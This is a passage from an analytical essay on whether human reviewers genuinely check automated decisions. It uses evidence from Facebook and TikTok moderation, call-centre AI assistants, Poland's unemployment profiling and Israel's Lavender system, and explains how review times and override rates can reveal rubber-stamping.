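The ten-second figure comes from the Guardian's May 2017 reporting on leaked Facebook manuals, which The Star summarised in *Facebook leaked documents show types of content it allows* (2017). In the fuller account in The Irish Times' *Facebook’s secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, moderators say they often have "just 10 seconds" because of the volume of work. The figure is therefore a complaint about workload, and Facebook is not known to have written it down as a limit. Facebook neither confirmed nor disputed the documents, according to the South African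 news site IOL.

SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) gives the Tampa target, and the local paper Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the site regularly missed it. Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, said CPL let them go because their accuracy had fallen to the mid-90s.

Short review times don't always come from a target. Miguel's managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. If he had seven hours at his desk, 300 posts would have allowed him 84 seconds each, far more than the 30 he took. Some of the remaining time presumably went to policy updates and questions, but many posts may have needed only a glance. A policy manager at the site told Newton, with his boss beside him, that most of what they saw was "very mild".

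Better evidence of a target's effect comes from Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts in Russian and English in Dublin. In his first year he had to review 60 to 80 posts a day, or one every six to eight minutes of an eight-hour shift. After CPL moved him to another building, the target rose to 350, or one every 82 seconds. He told Barrett that quality fell, and that moderators under this pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. The move also ended his access to Facebook's regional experts, so the higher target may not explain all of the decline.

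If Zaicev is right, hurried moderators tended to choose "ignore", which meant overriding the software when it had flagged the post. His account and the figures in the table are evidence that moderators rushed, but not that they confirmed a machine's labels.

### The fifteen-second rule in Nairobi

One document connects a machine's output with how much a moderator examines. In *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, published in Time magazine, Perrigo (2022) investigated Sama, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts from across sub-Saharan Africa. He saw Facebook guidelines under which moderators were to watch only the first 15 seconds of a video before passing it, provided that the title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor Facebook's AI had flagged specific points in the video.

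Fifteen seconds is about 0.2% of a two-hour video. When the software flagged no particular moment and the other signs looked innocent, the moderator was supposed to assume the rest was harmless without watching it. She was unlikely to catch a later violation that the software had missed, though catching such violations is one of the main reasons to have a human reviewer. As with Cigna's PxDx, the employer wrote default approval into the procedure, so a moderator who followed it would approve by default even without a quota.

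Perrigo suggests the rule might explain why hateful videos stayed up in Ethiopia during its civil war. In one two-hour video, a speaker called anyone married to a Tigrayan or an Oromo a traitor. After an Ethiopian group reported it, Facebook took at least three months to remove it. But Perrigo doesn't establish that a moderator ever opened the video, so an unread report would explain the delay equally well. The guideline shows what Facebook told moderators to do, but it doesn't show how often they did it or what they missed.

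Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that the guideline let moderators use their judgment and avoid wasting time on long videos that didn't appear to break any rules. This is reasonable for most videos, but the defence would be stronger if Meta had published the results of watching a random sample of the videos moderators passed to the end.

Sama's moderators also had a time limit for each post. According to employees, the 50-second target could rise to 70 seconds or fall to 36, depending on workload and staffing. Over eight hours of reviewing, a moderator would get through about 410 posts at 70 seconds each, or 800 at 36 seconds. The target therefore did not depend on how long the posts took to judge. A moderator who spoke to Coda Story about his work in Kenya had 60 to 70 seconds per post, near the top of this range.

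Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung after he led an attempted strike, and in May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi. *Meta Accused Of Human Trafficking and Union-Busting in Kenya* (Perrigo, 2022) lists forced labour among his allegations. The figures on handle time come from employees and company documents, not from court findings.

### Facebook's reply that it sets no quotas

Facebook has consistently denied that it rushes moderators. Ellen Silver, then its vice president of operations, wrote in 2018 that "content reviewers aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts". The company told Barrett that its contractors don't enforce quotas and that they encourage reviewers to take as much time as they need.

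The denial can be accurate about quotas and still be misleading. Sama's managers reviewed each moderator's average handle time every week, and a moderator who must average 50 seconds per post has to finish about 576 posts in an eight-hour day. Miguel had no quota either, but he had to explain a low count.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when a contractor sets the target. Sama employees said their managers told them "the client" noticed slow times, while Meta said it asked contractors not to hurry people. Sarah Roberts, whose book *Behind the Screen* is an ethnography of commercial moderators, told Barrett that outsourcing was a way "to achieve plausible deniability". Her remark fits these accounts, but it doesn't show that Meta wanted the 50-second target.

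The platforms also point to protections for moderators' wellbeing. Facebook announced standards in 2019 under which reviewers should be able to take a break whenever they need one, and its software lets them blur images or remove the colour. Pressure to keep scores up can make these protections hard to use. A former counsellor at Sama saw managers repeatedly refuse breaks on productivity grounds. One employee there never used the blurring because a mistake on an image he couldn't see clearly would lower his quality score.

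### What Digital Services Act reports leave out

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish much more about moderation than Facebook did in those years. They must report how they use automated tools, with indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate. They must also report how many user complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed as a result. A public database collects platforms' reasons for restricting content, and each entry shows whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated.

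None of these requirements covers the time a moderator spends on a post. Platforms must report the median time they take to act on a notice, but that time includes the wait in the queue. If a post waits 12 hours and a moderator then looks at it for 20 seconds, it counts as about 12 hours. Entries in the database also look the same whether the moderator read the post carefully or pressed "delete" at once.

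A platform's published error rate can fall when review gets worse. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts for removal, 100 of them wrongly, and the platform measures its error rate by how often moderators overturn a flag. If moderators read the posts and overturn 90 flags, the rate is 9%. If they confirm nearly everything and overturn only five, it falls to 0.5%, although the software hasn't changed. A platform can avoid this by having a separate team judge a random sample of posts without seeing the software's decisions.

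Reversals after complaints have a different gap, because they miss mistakes that nobody complains about. Users whose posts are taken down have an obvious reason to complain. People who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up, but if only software flagged it, there may be nobody to object. The database doesn't include decisions to leave a post up, because they restrict nothing. Zaicev's account and the fifteen-second rule both suggest that haste leads moderators to leave harmful posts up, the mistakes these reports are least likely to reveal.

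### TikTok's cuts and the posts that remain

The detailed evidence on pace is now at least four years old. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) still described "gruelling targets" for moderators who work for Meta and TikTok through contractors, but did not give figures for those targets. Since then, the clearest change has been in the number of moderators.

TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026 it proposed about 300 job cuts in Ireland and linked the reorganisation to its use of AI, according to Moise (2026) in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports that staff in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia also lost jobs. A month later, TikTok cut 250 jobs in the United States and planned to close its Nashville office. Begeek's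 *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) interprets this as part of the same shift towards automation. TikTok described the US cuts as a reorganisation for efficiency that would keep users safe.

TikTok says it removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The percentage covers only removals, so it leaves out every video that a moderator watched and allowed. "With automated detection" could also include videos that software found and a person then confirmed, so we can't tell from the figure how many removals had no human review.

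Automation that takes the easy posts can make an unchanged time standard far too short, although platforms can argue that it relieves moderators. Suppose that, of every 100 posts in a queue, 80 are easy and take 15 seconds to judge properly, and 20 are hard and take 150 seconds. If software starts to decide 70 of the easy ones, the average time a moderator needs per post rises from 42 seconds to 105.

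| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy posts left for moderators | 80 | 10 |
| Hard posts left for moderators | 20 | 20 |
| Total reviewing time needed | 70 minutes | 52.5 minutes |
| Average time needed per post | 42 seconds | 105 seconds |

A 50-second standard gave moderators more than enough time before the change and now gives them less than half of what they need. The number of posts has fallen by 70%, but the work by only 25%. If the employer cut its moderators by 70% to match the drop in posts, those who remained would have 21 minutes for 52.5 minutes of work. They would then be likely to rely on whatever answer was quickest, including a label the software displayed.

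This argument is weakest in assuming that software handles the posts that are easy for people. In comments that Moise relays from the Independent, a former TikTok employee said the software mistook fingers in the shape of a gun for a firearm and stains on a wall for blood. A person can dismiss either in a moment. If such posts make up much of the reviewers' queue, reviewers could work through it quickly. But the former employee also said that software struggles with coded combinations of emoji in comments, which probably take a person longer to judge too.

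TikTok also says it will create hundreds of specialised jobs in Dublin. Fewer, better-trained people could handle a harder queue well if they had more time for each post, but the company's removal figures don't show whether they will get that time. TikTok could check by giving experienced moderators two random samples from the human queue, one from before the cuts and one from after, and timing their reviews without setting a target. If the later sample takes much longer and the allotted time hasn't risen to match, moderators are more rushed than before.

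## Call centres: handle time and machine-written suggestions

A call-centre agent who needs another minute keeps a person waiting on the line, whereas a content moderator delays a queue. Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) note in *Making call center jobs better* that call centres are also known for electronic monitoring and tightly controlled schedules. In many of them, software now suggests replies, fills in forms or writes up the conversation, and the agent has to check its work under the same time pressure.

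### How call centres time an agent

The main measure is *average handle time*:

average handle time = (talk time + hold time + after-call time) ÷ number of calls

*After-call work* is what the agent does after the customer hangs up, such as writing notes or ordering a refund. If an agent takes 50 calls, talks for 250 minutes, keeps callers on hold for 50 minutes and does 100 minutes of after-call work, the average handle time is eight minutes.

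An agent's *occupancy* is the share of her available time that she spends handling calls rather than waiting for one. With eight-minute calls, she averages two minutes between calls at 80% occupancy, but only 53 seconds at 90%. *Schedule adherence* is how closely she keeps to the times set for taking calls and breaks. If she needs 40 extra seconds after each of her 50 calls and her employer counts that time as off schedule, her adherence over a shift of seven and a half hours drops from 100% to about 93%.

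Suppose a customer says a shop charged him twice, and the software recommends refusing a refund. The agent puts him on hold to check the payment record. Then her employer cuts the target handle time from eight minutes to six and a half.

| Part of the call | Eight-minute target | Six-and-a-half-minute target |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | 5 min | 5 min |
| Hold, while she checks the payment record | 1 min | 0 |
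| After-call notes | 2 min | 1 min 30 s |

The customer largely decides how long the talking lasts, so she has to cut hold and after-call time instead. The 19% reduction in the target has eliminated the check, and she tells the customer whatever the software recommends. She could keep the check by writing her notes in 30 seconds, but the next agent to open the case would have less information.

### How Canada's tax agency scored its agents

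How much pressure agents feel from a handle-time target depends on how much it counts in their evaluations. At the Canada Revenue Agency, accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's score, while schedule adherence and time spent on calls made up 45%, according to a 2025 audit reported by the radio station CJME. An agent who lost half the marks for accuracy and completeness would lose 4.5 points out of 100, and could recover them by earning another tenth of the marks for schedule and call time.

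The auditors also phoned the agency with general questions. Agents answered just over 54% of those about business tax or benefits accurately, but only 17% of those about individual tax, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres*. The agency objects that the 17% comes from 50 calls, and that general questions leave more to an agent's judgement (Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025)). Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate for such questions probably lies between 9% and 30%.

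The scoring can't fully explain these wrong answers. Agents were much more accurate on questions about a caller's own account, and the same evaluations presumably covered those calls too. The audit shows what managers rewarded, but it didn't test how agents treat a machine's recommendation. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada also found that only 18% of calls reached an agent within the service standard in 2024–25, which suggests why managers cared about time.

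### What confirming, editing and rejecting require

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of an assistant at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The assistant suggests what a customer's problem is and how to solve it, in cases such as refunds and exchanges. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), written by Airbnb employees, describes the company's software for writing notes on a case while the agent is still working on it. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week at a Chinese power company's call centre, where software fills in forms during calls. The table also includes an invented example, a fraud warning.

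| Machine output | To confirm | To edit | To reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested reply or refund solution (Taobao) | Send it with one click | Copy it into the chat box and revise it | Ignore it and write a reply |
| Case notes (Airbnb) | Leave them alone | Correct the text | Replace the text |
| Pre-filled form (power company) | Keep the default entry | Go through a pop-up window or trim the text | Delete the text and type a new one |
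| Fraud warning (invented) | Ask extra security questions or transfer the call | | Continue the call and record a reason |

An agent who approves suggestions by default still has to click to send a reply, but she doesn't have to do anything to approve a note or a default entry, which stays in the record unless she changes it.

Editing a suggestion can take longer than accepting it or writing a new one. A team leader at the power company told Qin and colleagues that she might have typed a short description of a problem faster than she could trim the software's long one. She also said that keeping the system's default suggestions would lead to "many errors". A wrong address is a serious error because the software uses the address to choose which local unit gets the job. The software also labelled customers' emotions, and it mistook normal volume for a bad attitude. Agents readily disregarded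 these labels, and doing so took no time. The researchers interviewed 13 agents but had no log data, so they couldn't measure how often anyone kept a wrong entry.

Time pressure should make agents more likely to ignore a fraud warning, because acting on it makes the call longer. It should also make them more likely to accept a prompt that the caller's voice matches the customer's, because they can then skip the security questions. These predictions are inferred from the steps involved, not measured.

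### When following suggestions improves the work

Confirming a machine's suggestion can be good practice. The best-known evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large US software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. An assistant built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT language model suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

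The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. This let the researchers compare how an agent's results changed when she got access with how colleagues' results changed over the same months without it, after accounting for her growing experience. Managers chose who went first, so the rollout wasn't random. But in an earlier pilot the company randomly gave the assistant to about half of some 50 agents, and the 22 recipients whom the researchers could identify showed similar gains over colleagues without it.

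With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from about two. The average chat had lasted 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. Neither the share of problems they solved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly.

New and less skilled agents gained the most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth did not resolve more problems per hour, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

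On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions, counting replies they typed themselves that closely resembled the software's text. Productivity rose by about 10% among agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month and by close to 25% among those who followed the most. These groups may have differed in other ways, but evidence from software outages suggests that agents who followed the suggestions also learned from them. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months were still faster than before they had it, and the improvement appeared among those who had followed it closely. Outages were rare, however, and the estimates are imprecise.

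These agents also had a reason to hurry, because their bonuses typically depended on chats per hour as well as the share of problems they solved. Managers said these bonuses made up 20 to 40% of take-home pay. The agents still rejected most suggestions, which is evidence that a speed incentive doesn't always produce default approval. But the most skilled agents followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think some may have accepted an adequate suggestion to avoid the effort of writing a better reply. The adherence figures can't show whether this happened, because they don't separate good suggestions from bad ones.

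### Busy agents at Taobao

In a randomised trial in early 2024, Taobao gave about half of 5,940 new agents an assistant that suggested replies for four weeks. On an average day, these agents sent its suggestions unedited in 21.9% of their chats and edited them first in 7.0%. Unedited use rose steadily over the four weeks, while edited use barely changed.

This could be a sign of growing default approval, but agents used the assistant less when they were handling more chats at once. A busy agent may find it quicker to send her own stock reply than to read a new suggestion. Taobao didn't assign workloads at random, so other differences between busy and quiet periods could also explain the pattern.

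Customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, and were no more likely to return with the same problem within three days. The assistant saved only about six seconds per chat. Among the top fifth of agents, however, ratings fell and slightly more customers came back. Ni and colleagues doubt that over-reliance was the cause, because these agents used the assistant least. They found instead that these agents spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer. A tool can therefore lower the quality of experts' work even when they don't accept its mistakes.

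Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers in a second trial at Taobao in August 2024. Software handled some standard chats by itself while a worker supervised. It alerted the worker when it got stuck or the customer became upset, and she could also step in unprompted. The company counted the chat towards her pay whether she or the software finished it, so taking over meant more work for the same credit.

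Customers' ratings of these chats fell substantially. Supervisors largely rescued the chats in which the software had run into a technical problem, but put less effort into those with upset customers, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Pay was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to timing, because the alert often came after the customer's frustration had built up. Supervisors who stepped in early on their own judgement did better. The workers also had other chats to handle at the same time, and those with the software gave these other chats more of their attention.

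### Whether anyone checks automatic summaries

Later agents and call auditors rely on the summary of a call. Wu and colleagues report that the share of time Airbnb's agents spent writing notes fell from 10% to 3% after software took over the task. Handling time fell by 3% compared with sites where software wrote one summary at the end. The machine's notes also scored higher for completeness than the agents' own in the company's tests. Customers may often be better off when a hurried agent leaves the machine's note alone instead of trying to rewrite it.

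Even people whose job is to check summaries miss errors, though. Airbnb had an expert audit 522 summaries and compared the results with those of ordinary human checkers. The published scores imply that the expert found about 25 summaries untruthful and that the checkers caught fewer than half of these. An agent with another customer waiting is unlikely to catch more. The errors she misses can also spread, because the software uses the notes she leaves in place when it writes later ones.

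The handle-time target determines whether the agent has time to check a machine-written summary. Suppose writing notes used to take her two minutes, while saving a summary unread takes ten seconds and reading and correcting it takes 45. If her employer lowers the target by 1 minute 15 seconds per call to reflect the time saved, she can still read and correct the summary, but if it lowers the target by 1 minute 50 seconds, she only has time to approve it unread.

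There is little direct evidence that agents save summaries without reading them. Wu and colleagues measured how much time agents saved and how satisfied they were, but didn't report how many errors agents left in the notes. The claim that handle-time targets cause agents to approve summaries by default is therefore an inference from the timing rules, supported by laboratory experiments on hurried people.

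### Workers' accounts and software that scores every call

Some workers may do extra checking instead. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reported on a survey of 168 call-centre workers by the Federation of Korean Trade Unions. The article's headline quotes a complaint that since the introduction of AI, "we spend an extra hour after shifts just on post-call processing". If workers spend that hour correcting the software's output, they are maintaining accuracy in their own time, but the quotation doesn't explain what the processing involves. In the survey, 60.8% reported worse conditions, and only 1.5% reported any consultation between management and workers about the technology. The sample was small and included workplaces without AI.

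In the United States, the Communications Workers of America union surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members in 2023. Most felt that AI tools sped up their work and expanded monitoring and related discipline. The union has an interest in the result, and the survey predates many of today's summary tools.

Some of the software scores the agents. In a statement to the US Senate, the union's Ameenah Salaam described programs that monitor agents' tone of voice, speaking pace and adherence to scripts, coach them during calls and alert managers. Software can score every call, whereas a human auditor can check only a sample, which is how Facebook's contractors calculated agreement scores.

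The Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found, in research with frontline workers, that some employers use these scores purely for coaching, while others enter them directly into performance evaluations. Workers who got the scores as coaching could adopt a suggestion where it made sense, but evaluations often left out the context. An agent who drops an unsuitable script to help a caller could then lose marks. If the scoring software treated suggested replies as part of the script, she would also have a reason to send one she disagrees with. The union's accounts support the general complaint about monitoring, but they don't document an agent losing marks for rejecting a suggestion.

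## What seconds per case and override rates prove

Taobao could count the suggestions its agents sent unedited, but that count doesn't show how many were wrong. Journalists, regulators and courts face a similar problem when they judge human review from outside. They usually have the average time per case or the override rate, and employers rarely collect either figure to find out whether anyone examined the files.

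### How many files a reviewer could have read

An average review time is most useful as evidence when it is shorter than the job could possibly take. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put the average reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a reviewer reads about 16 words in four seconds and 79 words in 20 seconds. A two-page letter of 600 words takes about two and a half minutes to read, not counting the time needed to compare it with anything else in the file.

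An average of 20 seconds doesn't mean that every case took 20 seconds, since a few long reviews may be hidden among many quick ones. But there is a limit to how many long reviews an average can hide. Suppose a proper examination takes at least two minutes. At an average of 20 seconds, 100 cases take 2,000 seconds in total, which is enough for 16 examinations and leaves almost no time for the other 84 cases. In general:

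largest share of cases examined = average time ÷ shortest time an examination takes

Statisticians call this result Markov's inequality. It holds however the reviewer divides her time.

| Average time per case | Most that could have had one minute | Most that could have had five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 7% | 1% |
| 20 seconds | 33% | 7% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 20% |

These limits are generous because they are calculated as if the remaining cases took no time. If every case takes at least two seconds to click through, reviewers who average four seconds per case can spend a minute on only about 3% of them.

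The calculation depends on the minimum time a review takes, so a critic has to justify that minimum for the specific task. A moderator can recognise pornography in a second, but nobody can assess a disability claim that fast. The fairest way to set the minimum is to time experienced reviewers on the simplest real cases, with no target to meet.

A long average time per case proves much less than a short one, because a reviewer who spends seven minutes on each case may be reading the wrong document or typing up a decision she made in the first ten seconds.

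### What the clock recorded

Before using the formula, an investigator needs to know when the clock started and stopped. Suppose a doctor spends two and a half hours reading 50 files on one screen, then signs all 50 decisions on another in ten seconds. If the software records only the time between signatures, it will show 0.2 seconds per case, although she spent three minutes on each. Batch signing alone is therefore weak evidence that the files went unread. Cigna's 1.2-second average is persuasive largely because former employees also said that the doctors never saw patients' records.

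Idle screens, by contrast, inflate the average. If the invented benefits officer leaves one file open during a 35-minute lunch, her average over 60 cases rises by 35 seconds. The median, the time for the middle case when all are ranked by length, would barely change.

Other employees may also have worked on the case before the reviewer saw it. If a nurse spends 15 minutes on a file and a doctor spends one, the two have spent 16 minutes on it in total. The nurse's time counts if the review is only meant to catch obvious mistakes, but not if the law or the employer promises the doctor's own judgment, because the doctor may be approving the nurse's recommendation by default.

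An investigator can learn more from the full log than from the average time per case. A reviewer who reads the files should take longer over long ones than short ones. If she takes 25 seconds whether a file has two pages or 40, she probably isn't reading it, even if her average looks reasonable.

### Why a low override rate proves little by itself

Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 (5%) are wrong, and reviewers override 60 (0.6%). Even if every override is justified, the reviewers catch only 12% of the errors and let the other 440 through.

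If only 0.5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 50 errors. The same 60 overrides could then include all 50, plus ten cases in which the reviewer rejected a correct recommendation.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors in 10,000 | Most that 60 overrides could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 60% |
| 5% | 500 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 6% |

The figures in the last column are upper limits. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong and the reviewers had picked their 60 overrides at random, they would have caught about three errors.

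An override rate means little without an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. With that estimate, a low rate can prove that review failed, but no rate can prove that it worked. Reviewers who override 5% of recommendations when 5% are wrong may have overridden correct recommendations and approved the incorrect ones. Spanish police officers departed from VioGén's risk score in 5% of cases, but that rate alone is not enough to tell whether they reviewed the scores well or not at all.

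Comparing reviewers can reveal a problem even when nobody knows the error rate. Suppose an office randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two reviewers, and one overrides a single recommendation while the other overrides 40. Both received about the same number of errors, so they can't both be right. The comparison doesn't show which of them is wrong, but the manager can use it to decide whose files to read first.

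### Finding the error rate

An employer can directly measure how many errors reviewers catch by placing *seeded test cases*, which have a known wrong recommendation, in the ordinary queue. If reviewers catch 12 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 6% and 20%. The employer can then estimate how many errors the software made in real cases. If an audit finds that 54 of the 60 overrides in real cases were justified, and those 54 are 12% of all errors, the software made about 450 errors. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the real number could be anywhere from roughly 270 to 840.

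Test cases work only if their errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The employees who design them will tend to choose mistakes they already know about, such as a wrong date of birth, and reviewers may learn to recognise the artificial files. The employer also has to make sure a missed test case never leads to a real decision.

In a *blind second review*, an experienced person decides a random sample of cases again without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This catches kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. But it is expensive, and small samples are of little use when errors are rare. If a sample of 400 cases contains two errors, the true rate could be anything from nearly zero to 1.8%.

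Second reviewers also make mistakes. If software is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the second reviewer in 3%, they will disagree in about 3.5%. An employer who counts every disagreement as a software error will then calculate an error rate about seven times too high. A third person can settle the disputed cases, but where the rule is vague, there may be no correct answer.

Organisations can count appeals at no extra cost, which is probably why people quote appeal figures so often. But appealed cases aren't a random sample, because the people affected choose whether to appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly, and its appeals panel always gets the right answer.

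| Who appeals | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of those wrongly refused, 1% of the others | 145 | 50 | 34% |
| 1% of both groups | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.2% of those wrongly refused, 1% of the others | 96 | 1 | 1% |

The agency wrongly refused 5% of applications in every row, yet the reversal rate ranges from 1% to 34%. The result in the first row is likely to occur when people know they have a strong case. The result in the last row could occur when wrongly refused applicants are too ill to appeal or don't know that software misread their records.

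Appeal panels often see evidence that the first reviewer didn't have, so a reversal doesn't always mean that she made a mistake. Some panels also defer to the original decision, and people don't appeal errors in their own favour. Appeals can still establish a minimum number of errors. If a sound panel reverses 50 refusals on the original evidence, at least 50 of the 10,000 were wrong.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

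The 0.6% in the example is close to the rate in Poland, where counsellors changed the category in 0.58% of cases under a system that sorted job seekers into three categories. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, takes this figure from a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to the directors of employment offices. *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas for AlgorithmWatch, gives it as just under one in 100 and describes it as an early statistic, so it may not hold for the tool's later years.

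The ministry also reported that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a category at least once. This is weak evidence of independent judgment, because one change in a whole caseload is very few. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. If each had profiled that many and every case had the same 0.58% chance of a change, about three quarters of counsellors would have made at least one. Only about half did, which suggests that many never or almost never used the option, though some may have profiled fewer people.

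Nobody has published an error rate for the Polish tool. If it put 1% of people in the wrong category, counsellors missed at least 42% of the errors, and if it misplaced 5%, they missed at least 88%. There is reason to doubt that it was almost always right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards in its data and in how its designers chose and applied the statistical model. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

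Given these criticisms, it is hard to attribute the low override rate to trust in the software. Both papers offer other explanations. A counsellor who changed a category had to type a justification, and the software displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. Niklas also mentions fear of supervisors but gives lack of time as the main reason.

According to the ministry's figures, the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014. The system answered eight of the 24 questions from its own records, which left the counsellor about 20 seconds for each of the other 16. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. In that time, counsellors had to ask the questions, enter the answers and give any thought to the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors never asked some of the questions.

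The override rate also leaves out much of the counsellors' influence. They chose which answer to tick without showing job seekers the list of permitted answers. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options, but homelessness wasn't among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills if she thought the problem was hygiene.

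A counsellor who expected a result she disagreed with could therefore change the answers, which needed no written justification and didn't count as an override. Sometimes she didn't need to change the category either, because the law let offices give people in the first category, those closest to finding a job, services meant for the second if the office could justify it. One manager encouraged his staff to do this with motivated clients to improve the office's performance figures.

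The 0.58% therefore shows that counsellors rarely rejected the finished result, but not that the software alone decided the other 99.42% of cases. According to Niklas, the computer was the ultimate decision-maker in many areas, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later mixed-methods study of the same tool, groups the influences on staff oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and a national percentage can't separate these influences.

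Appeals couldn't supply the missing error rate, because job seekers had no formal way to appeal against their category. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) recommended giving them one. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided which personal data the tool would use. The tribunal didn't rule on whether the counsellors' review was genuine. The system ended in 2019.

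### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious claim about seconds per case concerns Israeli air strikes in Gaza. On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation of a system called Lavender (reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’*, 2024). According to them, Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to the reporters anonymously, and four of them said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior.

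The 20-second figure comes from one of these officers, whom the article calls B. He said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," and added that he did dozens a day. The figure is his estimate of his own practice, not an average from records. He also said a person had to verify a target for "just a few seconds".

B. said he checked only that the target was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians followed. Twenty seconds may well be enough to recognise a man's voice, so the time matters less here than what the officer had to check. If 100 of every 1,000 people the system marks are not militants, and ten of those 100 are women, the check can catch at most ten errors, and the other 90, all men, will pass however long the officer listens.

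This account includes an error rate, which most do not. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found the system 90% accurate at identifying a link to Hamas. The army then approved its general use. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%.

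But that figure applies only to the conditions in which the staff measured it. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings, and that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. Lowering the threshold marks more people on weaker evidence, so the error rate presumably rose. The figure also depended on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas, a boundary the sources described as vague.

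If the officers' account is accurate, this was default approval under pressure to produce targets, and the army had adopted it as a procedure. B. partly defended it, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to be attacked. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

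The IDF and B. contradict each other on whether officers had to verify that a target was a militant. The IDF's reply describes what its directives require, while B. describes what he did, and officers may not have followed the directives. The reply gives no figures for how long analysts spent or how many people in the database they rejected.

The Guardian's report doesn't independently confirm the officers' account, because +972 shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper. Meyer (2024) pointed this out in Fortune's *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* and added that Fortune couldn't verify the accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The IDF could release the times and outcomes of its analysts' checks to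 independent investigators without naming any target.

### The European test of meaningful involvement

The GDPR sets no minimum review time or override rate. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". Their conditions, which resemble the UK's, are that the reviewer must consider the relevant data and be able to change the decision.

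Time per case is evidence of whether the reviewer considered the data. If she has 15 seconds and the relevant file takes three minutes to read, she can't have done so. The override rate is weaker evidence of whether she had any influence, because someone can examine a case carefully and agree with the machine. Neither figure reflects conditions such as the reviewer's expertise or the clarity of the screen, which the EDPS lists among its measures for effective oversight.

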